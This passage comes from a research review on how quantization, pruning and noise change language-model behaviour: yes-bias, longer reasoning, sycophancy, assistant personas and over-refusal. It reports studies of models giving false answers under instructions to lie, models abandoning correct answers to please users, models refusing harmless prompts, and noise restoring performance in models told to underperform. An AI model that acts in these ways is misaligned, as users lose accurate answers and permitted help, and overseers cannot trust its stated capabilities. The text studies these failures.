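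The same study also gives two examples that count against a general yes-bias. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19% in SmolLM2 135M and from 48% to 38% in Llama 3.2 1B. The correct answer was "yes" 62% of the time, so SmolLM2 moved far from both an even split and the true rate. These models may not be typical, because Abbas and colleagues singled them out for having the largest calibration losses.

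### True statements and instructions to lie

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to label simple statements as true or false. Most 4-bit versions did almost as well as the originals. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, labelled 97.2% of plain statements correctly at full precision and 95.1% or 96.8% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method.

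At 2 bits, the quantization method mattered much more. One version of the same Llama model scored 85.1% on plain statements and 92.0% on negated ones, such as "The capital of the United States is not New York". Another scored 68.5% on plain statements and 49.4% on negated ones, the latter no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B still scored 96.3% on plain statements at 2 bits.

When models answered freely, quantization didn't clearly move them towards either inventing facts or admitting ignorance. Fu and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o grade each answer for truth and for information. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

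| Version | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2 bits, better version | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| 2 bits, worse version | 56.2% | 29.1% |

If a model fell back on admitting ignorance, its answers should become less informative but no less truthful. The 4-bit versions changed slightly in this way, but one of the 2-bit versions became far more informative. In Llama 2 13B, both truthfulness and informativeness fell at 4 bits.

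The word "deceptive" in the study's title refers to a separate experiment, in which Fu and colleagues put instructions before the true-or-false questions, including one describing the model as a dishonest assistant that always lies. Such prompts often made quantized models give false answers, but a simple classifier could still separate true from false statements using the models' activations. In the upper layers, its accuracy was close to 100% with both honest and deceptive prompts. The false answers therefore don't show that quantization had erased the information about which statements were true.

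The prompt explicitly asked for these false answers, so they aren't a fallback. They also don't show that quantization makes models less resistant to instructions. Showing that would require a larger drop in accuracy from an honest prompt to a deceptive one in the quantized model than in the original. Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models noticeably susceptible to a prompt's framing, but they also report that deceptive prompts disrupted full-precision, 4-bit and 2-bit models alike. A subtler prompt, in which the user only mentions that some people believe a false claim, would be more informative because it doesn't order the model to lie. Fu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

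## Why do quantized reasoning models write longer?

Heavy quantization usually makes reasoning models, especially small ones, write longer responses. At common 4-bit settings, the increase is mostly modest, and there is little sign of it in ordinary chat answers. Part of the increase probably comes from quantization making the models weaker. The rest seems to come from models reopening questions they have already answered or never ending their response.

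A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. It may try an approach, check the result, then go back and try another. It ends the reasoning with a special marker. Users often see only the final answer, but they still wait for the reasoning and pay for it.

### When faster tokens make slower answers

The time a response takes is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. Suppose quantization makes a model twice as fast per token, but the model writes 4.5 times as many tokens. The response then takes 4.5/2 = 2.25 times as long. If the model writes only 32% more tokens, the response takes 0.66 times as long, and quantization still saves time. (Both increases come from 3-bit versions of the same model, described below.)

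Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found a case where longer output roughly cancelled the speed gained from quantization. The 4-bit software they used generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit original, but Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to work through a set of reasoning problems at 4 bits and 285 seconds without quantization.

On a busy server, delays can also grow by a larger percentage than the text does, because each long response holds up others. When Lian and colleagues made a larger model's reasoning 10% longer, the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word rose from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds.

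### Moderate and heavy rounding

The first broad study of the question, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun et al., April 2025), tested QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which consists of Qwen and Llama models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Outputs stayed close to their original length with 4-bit weights, with 4-bit keys and values in attention, or with 8 bits throughout. They grew longer with 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout, most clearly in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

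Only at the moderate settings is it true that quantized models do not write longer, as Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract. They also cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, so they could not have measured the most extreme growth. A later study of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model recorded an *average* of 38,793 tokens on a coding test at 3 bits.

That study, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not*, covers five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its most striking results come from the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

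| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Wrong answers | Wrong after reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 85.6% | 5.2K | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | 6.8K | 142 | 39 |
| 4 bits throughout (FlatQuant) | 66.4% | 8.0K | 168 | 64 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23.4K | 265 | 139 |

The two 3-bit methods differ greatly, but the comparison isn't quite fair to AWQ, because Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text. When Lian and colleagues switched the calibration text for a 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B from Wikipedia articles to mathematical reasoning, its accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and its average response length fell from 30K to 12K tokens. However, Liu and colleagues found AWQ less sensitive to calibration text than GPTQ, so the difference in text may explain only part of the gap.

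Across all 28 combinations of model and quantization method, the versions that lost the most accuracy tended to lengthen the most (the rank correlation between change in accuracy and change in length was −0.73). But eight of the 28 wrote less on average than the original model. Five of the six versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote less, including a 3-bit version that lost 5.3 points of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 14.5 points under 3-bit AWQ but wrote only 5% more.

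We would expect some of the correlation even if quantization had no special effect, because weaker models write longer anyway. Without quantization, the 14B, 7B and 1.5B Qwen models averaged 8.5K, 9.0K and 11.2K tokens over five tests, with accuracies of 70.7%, 63.5% and 48.5%. The 3-bit versions of the 7B model scored 56 to 57% and averaged 11.0K tokens, which is slightly long for their accuracy. A quantized model may therefore write longer because problems are harder for it, much as a weaker unquantized model does. That can't explain the 1.5B model under 3-bit AWQ, which averaged 28.0K tokens, far more than any of the unquantized models.

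### Correct answers that disappear

A correlation can't show that length causes errors, since a problem that has become too hard would produce both a longer attempt and a wrong answer. To examine this, Lotfi and colleagues classified the wrong answers by what had gone wrong, then changed the length directly to see whether accuracy changed too.

They labelled some errors by hand and had GPT-5 label the rest, after checking that it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as "overthinking" if the model reached the correct solution but didn't commit to it. For example, one problem asked for the largest eight-digit number in base 2. The 3-bit AWQ version correctly worked out 255, then continued reasoning about whether "eight-digit" might mean something else.

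Overthinking made up 52% of the errors under 3-bit AWQ, compared with 26% in the original model. Under 3-bit GPTQ the share was 27%, so overthinking errors doubled only because errors of all kinds doubled. Under AWQ, the other errors also rose, from 53 to 126, so the model had become worse at mathematics too.

The category also has a built-in bias. A 23,000-token trace that keeps changing direction will contain many candidate answers, which makes it more likely that one of them is right. Some of the 139 cases may be lucky guesses that the model had no good reason to keep.

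### What triggers another "wait"

To find the trigger, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original model and its 3-bit AWQ version the same text and measured how far their next-token predictions diverged. The predictions diverged most where the quantized model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least where it wrote mathematical symbols. The divergence also correlated strongly (0.92) with the entropy of the original model's prediction, so rounding changed predictions most where the original model's prediction was already uncertain. At those points, words of hesitation were 2 to 4 times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens.

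Their explanation is that when two next words are almost equally likely, a small error can make the model write "Wait", which starts a new line of reasoning. This fits the measurements but doesn't explain why errors would favour "Wait". Errors could replace "So" with "Wait" or "Wait" with "So", and KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction.

One possible answer is that errors without any bias can still lengthen the average. Suppose that each time a model reaches an answer, it stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes over the problem again. It then makes 1/0.5 = 2 passes on average. If rounding raises that probability to 0.8 for half of the problems and lowers it to 0.2 for the other half, the averages become 1.25 and 5 passes, and the overall average rises to about 3.1. Short reasoning has little room to get shorter, while long reasoning can grow until it hits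 the limit. (This works only if the shift lasts for the whole problem, which is more plausible for fixed rounding errors than for fresh noise.)

On this account, about half of the responses should get shorter. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) provides a rough check, although it tested a different disturbance. Two distilled models kept only a quarter of attention's stored keys and values, and their average response to MATH-500 problems grew by 38.8% in the Qwen model and 79.0% in the Llama model. Responses got longer on 399 of the 500 problems. That is well above half, so this disturbance, at least, seems to lengthen responses systematically.

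Neither Lotfi and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues replaced the rounding errors from quantization with random errors of the same size, as Kaya did in studying refusals. If random errors lengthened the reasoning just as much, length would be a better candidate for a fallback than any behaviour in the earlier sections.

### Penalizing hesitation

Lotfi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They listed 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction, such as "Wait", "perhaps" and "reconsider". Before the model samples each token, the software subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the logit of every listed token.

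With λ = 1, the penalty lowers a 40% chance of "Wait" to about 20%, but a 95% chance only to 87%. It therefore mostly affects close decisions, where rounding does most of its damage.

On MATH-500, the penalty raised the accuracy of the 3-bit AWQ model from 47.0% to 61.2% and cut its average length from 23.4K to 12.9K tokens. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and other errors rose by ten, so total errors fell from 265 to 194.

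Over six quantized versions of the 1.5B model and five tests, penalizing words of hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average, depending on λ. The experiment had good controls. Penalizing 50 random tokens did almost nothing, and penalizing the mathematical tokens that rounding had barely affected made responses less accurate and up to 41% longer. When Lotfi and colleagues instead made words of hesitation more likely, length rose by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34%, so forcing a model to hesitate can clearly cause errors.

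It is less clear how much of the original damage came from hesitation. The penalty recovered 14.2 of the 38.6 points lost under AWQ, or a little over a third. This may slightly overstate the recovery, because Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of λ and report the best one for each version, chosen on the same tests. The penalty also shortened the unquantized models' reasoning by 5.6 to 10.0%, so the habit it reduces was already present before quantization. Lotfi and colleagues likewise conclude that quantization amplifies an existing failure.

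### Longer reasoning, same accuracy

A model can also write more without getting more answers wrong. Lian and colleagues tested newer reasoning models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning:

| Version | Average accuracy, before and after | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit GPTQ | 74.8%, 74.6% | +3.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit simple rounding | 74.8%, 75.6% | +43.0% |
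| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit GPTQ | 74.8%, 74.7% | +19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit AWQ | 72.5%, 73.2% | +8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit GPTQ | 72.5%, 67.1% | +48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit AWQ | 72.5%, 45.7% | +276.1% |

The second row is hard to explain by the problems being harder for a weaker model, since accuracy didn't fall. In a separate test with software tools, the 3-bit GPTQ version of the larger model wrote 23.5% more reasoning but made almost the same number of tool calls per task (7.46, up from 7.44).

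Much of the extra length seems to be repetition. Lian and colleagues split the reasoning into steps and counted the share of steps that closely resembled at least one other step. On a coding test, this share rose for many problems under 3-bit GPTQ. However, the share would rise with length even if the model were no more repetitive, because a step in a longer trace has more other steps to resemble. If any two steps match with a probability of 1%, the share is 17% in a trace of 20 steps and 32% in one of 40.

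Lian and colleagues also found that reasoning grew more on problems that the original Qwen3-30B had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong. They conclude that the growth doesn't come only from problems that are too hard for the model. That may well be right, but the quantized model fails some of the problems that the original solved. Choosing problems that the original solved in a single attempt also favours attempts that went well by chance, and these may have been unusually short. Running the original again with a different random seed would show how much longer its reasoning gets on the same problems without quantization.

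Lian and colleagues always used the most probable next token, which removes random variation but also encourages loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that all the unquantized reasoning models it tested looped at low temperatures, smaller ones more than larger ones in the same family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found loops in 83% of the unquantized 1.5B distilled model's failed attempts at competition problems when it always used the most probable token, and in 48% with ordinary sampling. Lian and colleagues' largest increases may therefore be larger than what users would see. The effect itself doesn't depend on always using the most probable token, since Lotfi and colleagues found it with ordinary sampling.

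Asking the model to be brief did not reliably help. Telling the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps shortened its reasoning on the coding test by 30%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Penalizing every repeated token, not only words of hesitation, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Quantization-aware training, which adjusts the weights while simulating the rounding, worked best. At 3 bits, it gave an average accuracy of 68% with 9.5K tokens, close to the original model's 73% with 8.5K.

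### Verbosity, doubt or failure to stop?

Longer reasoning can mean three different things, and an average length doesn't distinguish between them:

| Explanation | Does the reasoning end? | What happens to a correct answer along the way? | What should help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Yes | The model keeps it | Training or prompting for brevity |
| Doubt | Usually | The model abandons it | Penalizing words such as "Wait" |
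| Failure to stop | No | The model may restate it until the limit | Forcing the marker that ends the reasoning |

A model's average response length can rise sharply even when most of its responses haven't changed. If 69% of responses kept their usual 5.2K tokens and the other 31% ran to a limit of 64K, the average would be 23.4K, the same as for the 3-bit AWQ model. We can't tell from Lotfi and colleagues' "overthinking" category whether quantized models' averages rise this way, because the category includes both responses that end with the wrong answer and responses that never end.

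Failure to stop is clearest in a study of recurrent models. These models replace some or all of the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory, which they update at every token. Rounding this memory after each update can let errors build up, because the next update starts from the rounded version. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) rounded the memory of Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct to 4 bits with a simple uniform method and tested the model on two sets of competition problems. Its average output rose from 18.9K to 63.4K tokens on AIME and from 33.6K to 64.2K on HMMT, close to the limit of 65,536. It solved no problems in either set, while the original model had solved 68% of AIME and 45% of HMMT.

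The averages are so close to the limit that almost every response must have reached or nearly reached it. They don't show whether the model was doubting correct answers, looping or writing nonsense. The same rounding also made the model less accurate on short tasks, where Yao and colleagues note that some of the 4-bit answers had lost the required format. General breakdown is therefore at least as likely an explanation for the long responses as endless doubt.

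In other experiments by the same team, the extra length looks more like verbosity. Combining their improved 4-bit method for the memory with 4-bit weights lowered Qwen3.8-27B's average accuracy by only 0.34 points but made its responses 31.6% longer.

Pruning can cause both verbosity, where responses finish but are longer, and failure to finish within the length limit. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) reported that pruning sometimes makes a reasoning model slower because it writes more, and that calibrating on the model's own reasoning helps. A later study that used this method, *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), separated finished responses from unfinished ones. On school-level mathematics problems, the average length of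 finished responses rose from 380 to 751 tokens, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On much harder competition problems, the share of responses that hit the limit rose by 13.1 points.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested a pruned version of a distilled Qwen model on problems that the unpruned model had solved. At 50% sparsity, on the harder MATH-500 problems, 68% of the pruned model's responses were still correct, 19% never ended their reasoning and 13% ended with a wrong answer. On a coding test, the figures were 38%, 38% and 24%. In both tests, the pruned model therefore failed more often by not stopping than by giving a wrong answer. Among the mathematics responses that ended, 84% were correct, but the problems they answered were probably easier.

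Two tests would show whether quantized models write longer because they fail to stop once they have an answer or because their reasoning becomes too confused to finish. Researchers could cut off the reasoning where the original model usually finishes, insert the end marker and score the answer. If accuracy recovered, the quantized model had already reached the answer and only failed to stop. They could also give both models the original model's finished reasoning and compare the probability each assigns to the end marker. A much lower probability in the quantized model would mean that rounding had damaged its ability to stop.

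Disturbance doesn't always make reasoning models write longer. Noise made the reasoning-tuned Ouro models described in an earlier section mostly skip their reasoning.

### Ordinary chat answers

There is less evidence on chat models, partly because of how engineers test compression. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) points out that speed tests usually fix the length of the response, which hides any change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) did measure length, with 220 responses from each version of two chat models:

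| Model | Version | Average tokens | Median tokens | Repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unquantized, two runs | 395, 395 | 369, 354 | 1%, 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 406 | 376 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3-bit | 414 | 380 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unquantized, two runs | 442, 448 | 391, 388 | 7%, 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 438 | 384 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3-bit | 495 | 346 | 23% |

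At 4 bits, neither average length changed by more than 3%. At 3 bits, Llama's average rose by about 50 tokens, but its typical response got shorter. About two more responses in every hundred reached the 3,000-token limit, which is enough to explain the whole rise. Even that may be chance, since a run without quantization that used speculative decoding, another way to speed up generation, averaged 505 tokens. The increase in repetitive responses is larger and looks more like real damage.

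Heavily quantized chat models seem to get stuck in loops occasionally, but they don't seem to write longer answers in general. This would make sense if reasoning models' extra length comes mainly from decisions about whether to check an answer again, because an ordinary chat answer contains few of them. One could test this directly by quantizing one model that can answer with or without a chain of thought, and comparing how much each kind of response grows on the same questions.

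## Why would training leave a model with these defaults?

Four explanations could account for the behaviour of disturbed models. A model that has lost information may return to base rates, meaning how often different answers appeared in its training. It may return to a default character, the helpful assistant that post-training taught it to play. It may overuse rewarded habits, such as agreeing or refusing, that have spread beyond the prompts they were meant for. Or it may have no learned fallback, and its most fragile behaviours fail first. None of the four explanations fits all the findings so far, but base rates and fragility fit more of them than the other two.

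### The best answer without any input

Suppose that answer *i* makes up a fraction f_i of the training data and that the input says nothing about which answer is right. The model must then give the same probabilities q_i every time. If it computes them from logits z_i with softmax, its average cross-entropy loss and the slope of that loss are

L = −Σ f_i log q_i, and ∂L/∂z_i = q_i − f_i.

The slope is zero for every answer only when q_i = f_i. Training therefore raises the logit of any answer the model gives too rarely and lowers the others until its probabilities match the frequencies. The second section used this result for single words, but it holds for any kind of response. If 60% of the yes-or-no questions in training have "yes" as the answer, the best blind prediction is a 60% chance of "yes".

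Reinforcement learning favors more extreme defaults. If "yes" is the correct answer to 60% of questions but the model can't tell which ones, saying "yes" 60% of the time gives an average score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question, at one point per correct answer. Always saying "yes" gives 0.6. Rewards can therefore turn a slight imbalance in the questions into a fixed default, although developers often limit this by penalizing large departures from the earlier model.

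None of this guarantees that a *disturbed* network will output base rates, since it never encountered disturbed activations in training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism that could produce this result. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits. The predictions usually moved towards the best constant answer, meaning the best single answer to give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on constants stored in the network. When the researchers computed the output from those constants alone, it was close to the best constant answer.

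This mechanism may not carry over to language models. Noise usually lengthens the residual stream vector instead of weakening it, and Llama models have no such stored constants (bias terms). If the final residual stream of a Llama model were all zeros, every token would be equally likely instead of matching its frequency in text. Something else would have to supply the frequencies, perhaps the token-frequency neurons from the second section. The pattern also had exceptions in the original networks, including inputs designed to fool them.

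### Which base rate?

Of a language model's many base rates, the one it falls back on may come from a small part of its training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For one model, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly. Where the pretrained model knew little about the question, the answer was B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the right answer when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even split over all four letters and the second towards an even split between B and C.

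Admissions of ignorance followed the same pattern. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and how often it gave that reply didn't depend on familiarity. So the default depends more on which replies the training data pairs with unfamiliar questions than on how often a reply appears overall.

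Rewards had a similar effect. With four options, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, and to decline when declining lost none.

This could explain why Llama 3.2 3B usually refuses questions it can't answer and Qwen3-1.7B often invents something. Their developers may have treated unfamiliar questions differently in post-training. But a disturbed model would show the same default only if the damage affected it the way an unfamiliar question does. Erasing a fact while leaving the name familiar might not trigger the default. The "can't answer" circuit in Claude misfires in the same way, when the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer.

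### The Assistant as a default character

Post-training teaches a model to write as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations from the rest. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model played the role fully in some answers and partly in others.

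They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as *reviewer* and *consultant* at one end and *bard* and *ghost* at the other. Ordinary answers lay close to the *reviewer* end, 3% of the full range away. The Assistant axis is the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the main direction was above 0.71.

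Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them take on other identities, which differed by model. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

A model that leaves the Assistant character therefore doesn't always end up in the same place. A random push is also unlikely to move it far from that character. Llama 3.3 70B uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a random push as long as the activation typically moves it along the axis by only about 1.1% of that length, and is as likely to move it towards the Assistant as away. The push could still weaken the character indirectly, because normalization shrinks everything the model has computed, including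 whatever identifies the speaker as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues didn't include random directions in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether this happens. None of the noise experiments in the earlier sections reported mystical prose.

Whether a model returns to the Assistant seems to depend on the prompt. In one conversation, a user had persuaded Qwen to play a criminal information broker, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the Assistant. Across thousands of messages, the content of the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). A disturbance that stops the model from using the prompt would also remove the prompt's influence on whether the model returns.

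Other evidence makes the default look much stronger in some models, but its strength varies widely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen2.5 14B to play a student who is bad at mathematics. It still solved 91% of a set of school problems, compared with 92.5% when playing a good student. Olmo 3.1 32B solved 19% as the bad student and 89% as the good one. These tests also changed the models' instructions rather than their activations. A model could ignore a role because it follows such instructions poorly, without having any tendency to return to the Assistant when its activations change.

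Parts of the character form long before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed directions for four traits, including sycophancy and malice, at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Directions extracted after about 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant. Preference training (DPO) reduced the effect of the sycophancy and malice directions but didn't remove it. If that reduction were easy to undo, a disturbance might bring these traits back, but the model would then be losing the effects of later training rather than returning to the Assistant.

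### What base models already do

If sycophancy is a rewarded habit, post-training must add something the base model lacks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

Two quantities were measured for each question. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus the log-probability of the suggested answer, and the push is the amount by which the added sentence reduces the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 3 can therefore change an answer with a lead of 2 but not one with a lead of 8, even though the user's influence is the same in both cases.

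Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claims had more influence than those of a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions across four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and the finished model trained from it. Much of this influence has little to do with deference. On one large set of exam questions, a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

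Post-training made the leads 2 to 20 times as large but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. The post-trained models therefore switched answers less often when the claim came with the question, even though the claim generally pushed them at least as hard.

Conversation had the opposite effect. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, but the finished models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. This tendency was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO then weakened it in Tülu 3 but strengthened it in OLMo 2.

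A newer study partly disagrees. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on every training stage of three open models. These are the percentages of sycophantic answers for OLMo 3 7B:

| Test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
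| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In the first row, and in the same test on the other two models, the base model changed its answer most often. Differences in the rebuttals probably explain why this conflicts with the earlier study. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to appeals to authority, arguments and citations, while the user in the earlier study only expressed doubt. When that user instead named an alternative answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time, regardless of how strongly it had favored its own. Base models may keep their answer when a user only expresses doubt but change it when the objection contains a claim.

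Both studies find that most of the post-training effect appears before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A disturbed model that agrees too much is therefore not necessarily falling back on approval-seeking it learned from human ratings.

If disturbing a model's computation shrinks the lead but leaves the push unchanged, the model should switch answers more often when a claim comes with the question, and finished models should withstand larger doses of disturbance than base models. In conversation, OLMo 2 already switches to the user's answer on all the questions where it holds its own answer most firmly. Weakening its knowledge could hardly raise that rate, so any large change would have to come from damage to its habit of adopting the user's answer.

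Post-training may also make this habit easier to damage separately from factual knowledge. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize ordinary true and false statements from activations, then used them to detect answers that a model had changed to please the user. The classifiers scored 0.74 on the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 on the chat version (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the chat version apparently represents sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods than the base version does. In another test, steering along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Because that steering was deliberate, the result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that an undirected disturbance could damage the habit separately.

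### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Training on one prompt changes a model's answers to others because all prompts share the same weights. Let J(x) describe how the logits for prompt *x* change when each weight changes slightly. A small training step on *x* changes the logits for another prompt *x′* by approximately

Δz(x′) = −η K(x′, x) g, where K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ.

Here η is the step size, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for *x*. If the logits for the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways, *K* is large, and learning to refuse one prompt also makes the model more likely to refuse the other.

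Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used this equation to study over-refusal. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to reject over 90% of harmful prompts, but their rejection rate for harmless prompts with alarming wording also rose above 20%. For example, a question about eliminating jobs at a company is harmless but uses similar words to one about "terminating" people one dislikes. The team found that *K* between harmful prompts and alarming harmless ones stayed high throughout training.

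In the early and middle stages of training Qwen2.5 1.5B, refusal spread to ordinary prompts. The probability that the model would refuse a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%. Lu, Xu and colleagues infer that small perturbations could then cause a refusal more easily.

A simple calculation supports this without assuming that disturbance favours refusal. Suppose a random disturbance is equally likely to raise or lower the logit for refusing by 2. For a harmless prompt with a refusal probability of 10%, the probability becomes either 45% or 1.5%, which averages to 23%. For a harmful prompt with a refusal probability of 90%, the average falls to 77%. If refusal spreads to harmless prompts during training, disturbance can therefore make over-refusal more common while making refusal of harmful prompts less common.

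The habit explanation predicts more specifically that refusals should rise most on prompts that resemble the harmful ones in training. In Kaya's results on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, Llama 3.2 3B refused more of them after quantization, as predicted, but Qwen3-4B refused fewer. Olmo's learned "no" is a clearer case of a habit that spread during training, but it doesn't show that disturbance strengthens such habits.

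### When nothing was learned as a fallback

As in the earlier example of refusal, suppose a behaviour appears whenever an internal score is above zero. If a disturbance adds a normally distributed error to the score, the chance of losing the behaviour depends only on the margin (the undisturbed score) divided by the error's standard deviation:

| Margin | Lost when the error is 1 | Lost when the error is 2 |
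|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

A model can seem to have a fallback even if training never prepared it to do anything when disturbed. If a disturbance weakens one behaviour, the opposite behaviour becomes more common, and an observer who measured only the first might call the opposite a fallback. Researchers have also reported that noise can restore performance in models told to underperform, which makes sense if following that instruction is more fragile than the underlying ability.

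What a model learns last isn't always the most fragile, because late training can leave large margins. In the sycophancy experiments, post-training greatly enlarged the leads. Fornasiere and colleagues also measured how much dropout each stage of Olmo 3.1 32B could tolerate before it began to fail simple questions about a disturbed sentence. The limit was 72% of coordinates in the base model, 64% after supervised fine-tuning and 66% after the two later stages, so post-training hardly changed the robustness of basic comprehension. Post-training could still have added other behaviours with much smaller margins.

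Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning produces fragile behaviour. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model's training as an agent collapsed when noise was added to its weights or dropout was applied. However, training repeatedly feeds a model's mistakes back into its next update, so a collapse during training doesn't mean that the finished model would fail under the same noise.

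Margins are only part of the explanation, because models are much more sensitive to disturbance in some directions than in others, as *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also found. A few sensitive directions can account for most of the average response to noise. If 40 of 4,096 directions had a curvature of 1,000 and the rest had a curvature of 1, the 40 would account for about 91% of the average second-order effect. A behaviour that depended on those directions could fail early even if the model had learned it first.

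### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Findings that fit | Findings that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Llama-7B favoured common words after losing one weight. Strong pushes moved Llama 3.2 3B and, in one case, Qwen3-1.7B towards their usual mix of refusals and inventions. | Some quantized reasoning models wrote several times their usual length. |
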